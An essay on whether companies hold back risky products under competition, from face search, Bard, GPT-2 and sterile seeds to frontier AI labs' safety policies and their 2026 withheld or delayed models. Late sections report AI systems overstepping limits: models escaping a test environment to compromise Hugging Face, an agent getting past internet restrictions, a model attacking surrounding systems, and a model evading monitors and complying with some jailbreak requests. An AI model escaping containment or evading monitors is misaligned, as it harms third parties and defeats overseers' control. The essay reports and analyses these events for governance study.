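Some people think competition always erodes restraint eventually, while others think it does so only under certain conditions, for instance when the product is very profitable and easy to copy. The American ban on germ weapons is evidence against the first view, because it lasted even though the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. But the United States kept its nuclear weapons, so it gave up little that it needed, whereas a company that withholds something its customers want usually has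 more to lose.

### How a rival changes the decision

A simple illustrative calculation shows how a rival affects the decision to hold back. Let *H* be the expected harm from releasing a product, and *q* the chance that a rival will supply the same thing anyway. Let *r* be the share of the harm that the company counts as its own, and *B* the profit it gives up by holding back. Holding back prevents the harm only if no rival supplies the product, so the expected harm prevented is *H* × (1 − *q*). Holding back is worthwhile for the company when *r* × *H* × (1 − *q*) is greater than *B*.

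Suppose *H* is 100, *B* is 30, and the company counts all the harm as its own, so *r* is 1. If *q* is 0.2, the company prevents 80 of harm by holding back and gives up 30, so it should hold back. If *q* is 0.8, it prevents only 20 and still gives up 30. It breaks even when *q* is 0.7. Few companies count all the harm, because much of it falls on strangers who can't sue. If *r* is 0.4, the break-even value of *q* drops to 0.25, and if *r* is below 0.3, the company will release the product even if it has no rival.

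The chance that at least one company releases the product can be high even when each is likely to hold back. If six companies could release it, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six hold back is only 53%. For that chance to reach 90%, each company would have to be about 98% likely to hold back.

The calculation treats *B* and *q* as fixed, but both can change. A rival's release can raise *B*, because customers may leave a company that offers nothing similar. The company's decision can change *q*, because rivals may follow its example, or its frustrated engineers may quit and build the product elsewhere. The calculation also treats the six companies' decisions as independent, which they would not be in practice. A frightening accident could make all six more careful at once, and one release could persuade the other five to follow.

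A company that holds back for a year may give people a year to prepare, even if a rival then releases the product. The company can also still change its mind, which it usually can't do after a release. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) gives the example of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its developers stopped offering it shortly after its release, but people could still use it through various websites.

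### Face search

At a technology conference on 31 May 2011, Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said that the company had built face recognition technology but "withheld it" because of privacy concerns. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then withheld. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, a commentary whose author doubted him, reports the remark. About two weeks earlier, according to Newser's *Google* (2011), Schmidt had called a database of faces "crossing the creepy line" and predicted that some other company would cross it.

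Schmidt described the system's accuracy in a talk at the University of Minnesota, which the Star Tribune reported. Given a picture of a room, it had a 50% chance of identifying anyone who faced the camera and had at least 13 photographs online. That is accurate enough to alarm people, but the system would have needed more work before anyone could rely on it.

*New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill said in a talk published by UVA Law that Facebook also built something similar and withheld it. This surprised her, since neither company had a reputation for caution about privacy. In 2019 she came across Clearview AI, a small New York company whose app could identify a stranger by searching some 3 billion faces copied from the public internet. Its main founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. He could build Clearview's app largely because other people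 had published the components. Hill calls Clearview "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one" in Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). The large companies' restraint may have helped Clearview by leaving the market empty.

Google had given up fairly little. Hill mentions a million-dollar contract between Clearview and the Department of Homeland Security, a sum that would hardly show in Google's accounts, whereas a privacy scandal could have cost Google a great deal. There is no public record of what Google's own engineers thought of the decision. Hill interviewed many of the people who had advanced face recognition over the decades and found that each had assumed someone further along would deal with its consequences for society.

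Competition from Clearview defeated the purpose of Google's restraint, but Google does not appear to have followed Clearview into the business. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has come closer to doing so. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, describes a *WIRED* investigation that found code for a feature called NameTag in the phone app for Meta's glasses. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was still only exploring the idea. Meta removed the code a day after *WIRED* found it and denied that the timing was related, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

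Clearview limits its face search service to the police, but anyone can now pay about $30 a month for PimEyes, a search engine with a smaller collection of faces. PimEyes customers are allowed to search only for themselves, but Hill found no technical measure that enforces this rule. Authorities in Europe, Australia and Canada have found that Clearview's practices break their privacy laws, but enforcing those laws against a foreign company is slow. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Clearview's challenge to a British fine was due before the court from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) explains that Clearview argues its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, and that an order to delete its data could end its business.

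### Google's chatbot

Google's restraint over chatbots did not last, and in this case the builders' opinions are on record. Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. Google described it in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the type of model behind later chatbots, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA.

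Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the two men wanted Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into the company's voice assistant, and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked them to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbots the following year. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

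They had complied with the decision while they worked at Google but plainly never accepted it. They also disagreed with the company about whether the work was finished. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could safely use every day. Both sides had a point. The program could hold a convincing conversation about almost anything, but tools built on it sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

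Shazeer wrote a memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. But search advertising already supplied most of the revenue of Google's parent company, which was nearly $283 billion in 2022, and a chatbot that embarrassed Google or replaced its search page could have damaged that business. So at first, holding back may have cost Google nothing, or even protected its income. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), co-founder Sergey Brin recalls that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He also describes neglect rather than restraint, saying that Google had not taken the technology seriously enough or invested enough in it.

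After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, they thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, told the group that reviewed products that it might have to compromise to speed things up. The reviewers concluded that Bard, Google's new chatbot, was not ready and could cause harm, but Gennai overruled the group.

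Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Shortly before the public release, it asked employees to try Bard. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) recounts that one called it "a pathological liar" and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. There was pressure at Meta too, where employees were circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

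Much of this account comes from current and former employees, and the unhappy ones may have been the most willing to talk. Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing a product and that it had made LaMDA safer over the years. It had also considered releasing a version in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Still, gradual improvement does not easily explain why Google, after refusing for years, changed its mind in about three months over its own reviewers' objections. ChatGPT raised *q* to 1 for chatbots in general and threatened Google's main business at the same time.

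The refusal also proved expensive for Google, which paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought Shazeer back. In June 2026 he left again, for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A company that withholds a model can still lose the people who know how to build it. This does not always favour the less cautious employer. Axios lists money, computing power and a company's prospects among the things top researchers consider, along with whether its leaders will use their power responsibly.

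### GPT-2

OpenAI had itself held back a model three years before ChatGPT. It feared that people would use GPT-2, a text generator that was tiny by the standards of 2026, to produce spam and disinformation cheaply. In February 2019 it released a version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full model in November.

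OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published the result before OpenAI had released the full model. The students wanted to show that a malicious person could easily copy it too, and that withholding part of it was therefore futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

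Another team, at the University of Washington, built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it believed this would help people defend against such news. The team at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, then released it to everyone some months later. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made a similar case for publishing his own team's model.

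OpenAI chose to release GPT-2 in stages, and each stage made the next one more likely, so the model is a poor example of rivals breaking a company's restraint. OpenAI also reported "minimal evidence of misuse" during the release. Hagendorff doubts that this meant much, because OpenAI was mainly watching online communities, where it could not see private plans. The model was finished, but OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the delay cost it little money, and the publicity probably did not harm its reputation. The case shows how quickly outsiders can copy a model that is cheap to train, but it is weak evidence of whether a company will hold back a valuable one while rivals sell theirs.

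### Sterile seeds

The best-known case of commercial restraint that held is in agriculture. In March 1998 Delta and Pine Land, an American cottonseed company, and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make crops with sterile seeds. Before selling the seed, the company would treat it with a chemical that switched on an inserted gene. That gene's product would cut out a piece of DNA that had been keeping a toxin gene inactive. The crop would grow normally, but late in the season the toxin would kill the embryos in the new seeds. Farmers could sell the harvest but could not replant it, so they would have to buy seed again the next year.

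Campaigners named the method "Terminator" and argued that it would hurt poor farmers who save seed. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, became their main target. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, urged Monsanto's board to give up the technology. That October its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, publicly promised Conway that the company would not commercialise sterile-seed technology. AstraZeneca, another large seed company, made a similar promise. In May 2000 the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests of such seeds until there was enough scientific evidence to justify them. They reaffirmed the recommendation in 2006. India and Brazil also passed laws against the technology.

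The promise was easier to keep than it sounds because nobody had a crop with the complete system ready for sale. Monsanto was mostly giving up a patented idea that still needed years of work. It also had other ways to stop farmers from replanting. Its contracts forbade them to save seed, its patents let it sue those who did, and farmers who grow hybrid maize already buy new seed each year because saved seed yields poorly. Sterile seeds would have made the ban on replanting cheaper to enforce, particularly in countries where suing farmers is impractical, but Monsanto could make a great deal of money without them.

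Delta and Pine Land did not accept the decision. One of its executives said in early 2000 that the company had never slowed down and still meant to bring the technology to market. Monsanto, which had made the promise, bought Delta and Pine Land, the keenest rival, in 2007. The promise had weakened by then. Campaigners had noticed in 2006 that Monsanto was describing it as covering only food crops, which would have left out cotton, Delta and Pine Land's main business.

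Even so, no company appears to have brought such seeds to market by 2026. The original patent expired around 2015, so Monsanto's ownership no longer explains this. A better explanation is that a seed company has to get its crops approved country by country and then sell them openly to farmers, many of whom hated this product. Ton-That, by contrast, needed no licence to start copying photographs, and the people in them were not his customers.

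### The argument that someone else will do it

Schmidt's prediction about face search came true, so people who think restraint is pointless because someone else will do it anyway can cite it. A stronger version of their argument is that restraint makes things worse, because if careful companies stay out, the first supplier will be whoever worries least about the harm. A company like Google might have offered a face search that found only people who had agreed to take part, and perhaps attracted enough customers to leave little room for Clearview. Bard also gives this argument some support, since a company that holds back for years and then releases a product in a panic may take less care than if it had started earlier.

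Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the chance that another group will publish the same thing, though they can still consider whether an attacker could make the discovery alone. Researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than what difference one publication makes.

The six companies in the earlier illustration show why this is a serious reply. Each has to guess what the other five will do. If a company thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hold back, there is a 59% chance that all five will, so by holding back it gives up 30 to prevent 59 of harm on average. If it thinks each is only 75% likely to hold back, the chance falls to 24%, and the company releases the product. Six companies with the same product and the same concern for the public could therefore all hold back or all release,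 depending on what they expect of one another. A company that tells everyone the product is inevitable makes release more likely, because it leads the others to expect that their rivals won't hold back.

Hagendorff also argues that new inventions are not certain to appear, so "someone else will" should be "someone else might", with a probability attached. That is correct, but the argument still depends on an estimate of *q*, which may be high. Hagendorff's other point is that good behaviour spreads, and that a researcher who holds back sets an example. At least two of the studies cited for this concern households that installed solar panels after others nearby had done so. Those households were not competing for customers, so the finding may not apply to companies that are.

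A more practical weakness of Shevlane and Dafoe's question is that it can restrain only people who ask it. Hill says the technology companies had all agreed that nobody should build an app for identifying strangers, but Ton-That was not part of that agreement. Google's and Facebook's restraint still left several years before Clearview became widely known, during which a government could have passed a law. Illinois had restricted the collection of biometric data in 2008, but Congress passed nothing that addressed what Clearview does.

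The international moratorium on sterile seeds came only seven months after Monsanto's promise, and it also covered companies that had made no promise. A company that cannot count on such a rule can make its promise conditional on what its competitors do, as some AI companies have done, but then one rival's release may free all the others from their promises.

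## What frontier AI companies have promised about holding models back

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to hold models back both depend on what competitors do. OpenAI promises to hold a dangerous model back until it has good enough safeguards, but reserves the right to relax those safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. It now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

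### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protections required at each level of dangerous ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

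Over the next twenty months Anthropic loosened many of the policy's details. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still well short of each danger threshold, and allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. In its running notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to small breaches of the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to that standard.

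Despite these changes, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) retained the central promise, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July. It contains a promise to delay development and deployment in two situations:

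- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every company with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

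Both promises cover only "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a science undergraduate make a chemical weapon does not qualify because of that ability alone. Anthropic promises to keep protections for that kind of model at least as strong as its current ones. This arguably means it would not release the model without them, but it does not explicitly promise to delay.

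Anthropic also makes no promise in the policy to delay if a poorly protected rival is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by holding back. It makes no such promise if it can't tell how close or how careful its rivals are, either. Under version 2.0, by contrast, doubt about a model's safety was a reason for restraint, because Anthropic had to make the case that the model was safe.

Anthropic's promise to wait when it is ahead can also expire before it finishes its safety argument. If it has a six-month lead but needs nine months to make the argument, it has promised to wait only six months.

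In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, a freedom it already had. In July it clarified what counts as doubling the pace of progress. If AI tools greatly speed up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down so that overall progress stays steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. It explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. A model could therefore be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research without triggering the promise.

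### Reporting a breach

An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The company promises to investigate and to protect the employee from retaliation. It also promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Roy Woodruff had no comparable protection at Livermore in the 1980s, when the laboratory's director stopped him from sending his letters.

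If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell its board. It "may" also tell the public, but doesn't have to. About once a year, it pays an outside firm to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It must get an outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its directors, can request a review in other cases. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of it. But Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, and it may have released the model by then.

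### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI rules, summarises it as limiting deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and applied them to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It counted harms as "severe" only if they were on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

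A model that OpenAI rates High for hacking risk needs safeguards before large-scale internal use as well as before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be enough. This rule is demanding, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the halt.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026, it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still promised to revise the framework. It said the company had paused some training and imposed stricter security on the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for the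 model.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

These conditions bar a company from quietly matching a careless competitor's safeguards. But if five companies adopt the same provision, each with safeguards worth 80 points out of 100, and a sixth releases a similar model with safeguards worth 30, each of the five could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the sixth. The condition about overall risk might not stop them, because another model makes less difference the more harm the sixth company's model can already do.

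OpenAI added to these rules on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

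In November OpenAI described two reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to staff use and one before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. During research, a model is isolated from the internet. Before staff can use it for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether people can monitor it, including by replaying records of real programming work to see how it would have acted. This review matters because a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and publishes the results, and outsiders also test the most capable models.

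This fills part of the gap that Kwon and Casper found in rules on internal use, since a model now has to pass a review before OpenAI's own staff can use it. But the company still decides what counts as passing. When it declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

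| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers restraint | A model that could automate AI research, in either of two competitive situations | A model with High ability (before release) or Critical ability (during development) |
| What the company must show | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or protections as good as its competitors' | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
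| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if the argument leans heavily on risks from other companies | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a group that company leaders appoint; the board can reverse the decision |
| Who outside hears about it | The public, through edited risk reports; outside reviewers in some cases | The public, through test results for major releases; outside testers in some cases |
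| Main exception | No promised delay if a poorly protected rival is close | Weaker safeguards if a rival has released a similar model without comparable ones |
| How the text changes | The board approves changes after consulting the trust; Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect | The advisory group recommends changes and company leaders decide |

OpenAI has since brought in more outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These evaluators may make it harder for OpenAI to ignore bad results, but under the framework its leaders still make the final decision.

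### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, works much like OpenAI's. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. The company has extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google also notes that protections do less good if other companies don't adopt them, and says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with.

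In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model with "critical" risk and not to release one with "high" risk until it had reduced the danger. A model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta has described in advance. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta's would arguably no longer be unique, so Meta might be free to release it without invoking any exception for rivals.

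xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical conditions in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous requests in its tests, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. An outsider could check these numbers more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize". But a precise condition can still be a weak one, and a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

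### Whether anyone outside can forbid a release

The promise sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit applied to any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set themselves. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a report for that summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its tests let it verify that safeguards "reduce risk to acceptable levels prior to any model release". The Seoul promises gave nobody outside the companies the power to check this or to stop a release.

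California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some company promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but it cannot forbid a release. A company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

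The law does not necessarily enforce the best-known promises. Anthropic states in its policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law, while the Preparedness Framework remains its own policy. In the legal document, OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The harms covered include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Employees who want to know what OpenAI could be penalized for can therefore consult the lesser-known *Frontier Governance Framework*.

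In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and made the law much more like California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives the state no power to block a release.

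Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they are obeying the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a company that refuses.

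This is still weaker than the FDA's control over new drugs, because an AI company can release a model in Europe without the Commission's prior approval. The company could also sell the model outside Europe despite the Commission's order.

### Weaker promises or more honest ones

Critics of Anthropic's rewrite think the company softened its promise just as the promise was about to become hard to keep. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely instead on arguments that it finds reasonable. thezvi also writes that Anthropic had already changed some requirements "when inconvenient".

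The dates partly support this complaint. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first having to meet it. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and two weeks later it rewrote the policy. But in the meantime it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, even though it judged that this model had not crossed the threshold.

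Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Critics can reply that Anthropic abandoned the promise before anyone had tested it. A defender can answer that dropping it then was honest, since a company that expects to break a promise should say so before other people rely on it.

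Anthropic (2026) said when it announced version 3.0 that it also wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Some later changes bind it more tightly. In April 2026 it let the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it required itself to disclose when it had removed something from a public risk report. A company that only wanted fewer constraints would have little reason to make those changes. But the July revision also entitled fewer employees to see the full reports, at least 200 rather than all staff with ordinary clearance.

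As an invented example, suppose that on 100 occasions Anthropic has a dangerous model that would be costly to hold back. The old promise covered all 100. If Anthropic would have kept it 30% of the time, it would have held back 30 models. Suppose the new promise covers only 25 of these occasions, because on the others a careless rival is close. Even if Anthropic always keeps the new promise, it holds back only 25 models because of it. The new promise leads to more restraint only if Anthropic would have kept the old one less than 25% of the time.

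Defenders may believe this. If they are right, the old promise did harm, because a government that trusted it had less reason to pass a law. But a broken promise has some use, because everyone can see that the company's restraint has failed. If Anthropic releases a dangerous model in a situation the new policy doesn't cover, it won't have broken a promise, and its employees will have no breach to report.

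The old promises also had effects whether or not Anthropic would have paused. thezvi credits the policy with getting the company to build stronger safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Anthropic hopes that its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, will put similar pressure on its staff to finish difficult safety work, but it describes these as goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

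Both companies now say the solution is limits that also bind their rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures that make companies easier to monitor and change their incentives. OpenAI says it will "soon" publish concrete proposals for controlling the pace of development.

In a roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic argued that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not. The framework could restore much of what Anthropic gave up in February if it sets limits that a government could enforce on every developer, but a careless rival could still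 ignore it if it only recommends a slower pace.

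## What the companies did when a model was ready

While Anthropic and OpenAI were rewriting their promises in 2026, both delayed, limited or cancelled finished models. They also paused some training, and news reports often confused these pauses with the decisions to hold back finished models. Withholding a finished model is a better test of a promise not to deploy, because the company turns away customers who would pay for the model today, while pausing training delays a model the company does not have yet.

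### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Other customers had to wait until 9 June, when the company launched Claude Fable 5, a different model of the same class. According to the launch announcement, Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were in place. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) describes this as holding Mythos back for four months. That is roughly right, since staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, about three and a half months before the general release on 9 June. But the figure includes the time any company spends testing a new model.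 If Anthropic would have needed two months for ordinary testing, being cautious added only about six weeks.

Amodei said that by waiting, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He had reasons to stress the loss, since he was answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI about a month before Anthropic's shares began trading. Still, the lead was real, and it did not last. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had therefore not sold a Mythos-class model to the public for close to half of its eight-month head start over GLM-5.3.

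*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), a timeline published on 16 June, reports that the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models. This must have happened within a week of the general release, even though Anthropic had decided that its safeguards were good enough. The government's motive is hard to judge from outside, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

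The shutdown did not keep this line of models off the market for long. The Dutch blogger Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, also says the government pulled Fable 5, but by 12 September he was writing with its successor, Fable 5.1. The episode is the year's clearest case of outside control over a finished model. Neither California's law nor New York's allows a state to do what the White House did.

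### OpenAI's August pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI's summer pauses began after its models escaped their test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume.

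Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the accident, caused further delays. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company could no longer rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier AI company committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of hacking risks. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

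OpenAI intended to release Astra and was deciding when. Three days after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would release the model eventually.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns a score. The pause covered the latest models the company intended to deploy, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays" from the security work. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Anthropic said at the time that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause.

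On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after its first public warning. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a rollout that started with customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, and would later include ordinary paying users. Only a small group of testers initially got the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with the restricted release of Mythos, though OpenAI planned to extend access to general customers much faster.

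OpenAI published evidence that Astra had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help that were designed to get around its safeguards, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, Sol tried 56% of the time to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did.

A model that refuses 91.5% of such requests still complies with about one in twelve. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses separate programs that check requests and can stop the model. Outsiders could see that Astra had done better than Sol, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

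On the day of release, OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Six days later, the company added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

OpenAI held back the model with its highest danger rating for less than a month, whereas Anthropic had held back Mythos-class models until June. Competition may be part of the reason. Anthropic was ahead in the spring and could wait, while by September OpenAI was trying to catch up. But OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February, so it had less left to build.

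### The model that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after an AI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using tools with them. The pause ended on 1 October. It was a decision about how to do research safely and did not involve withdrawing any product.

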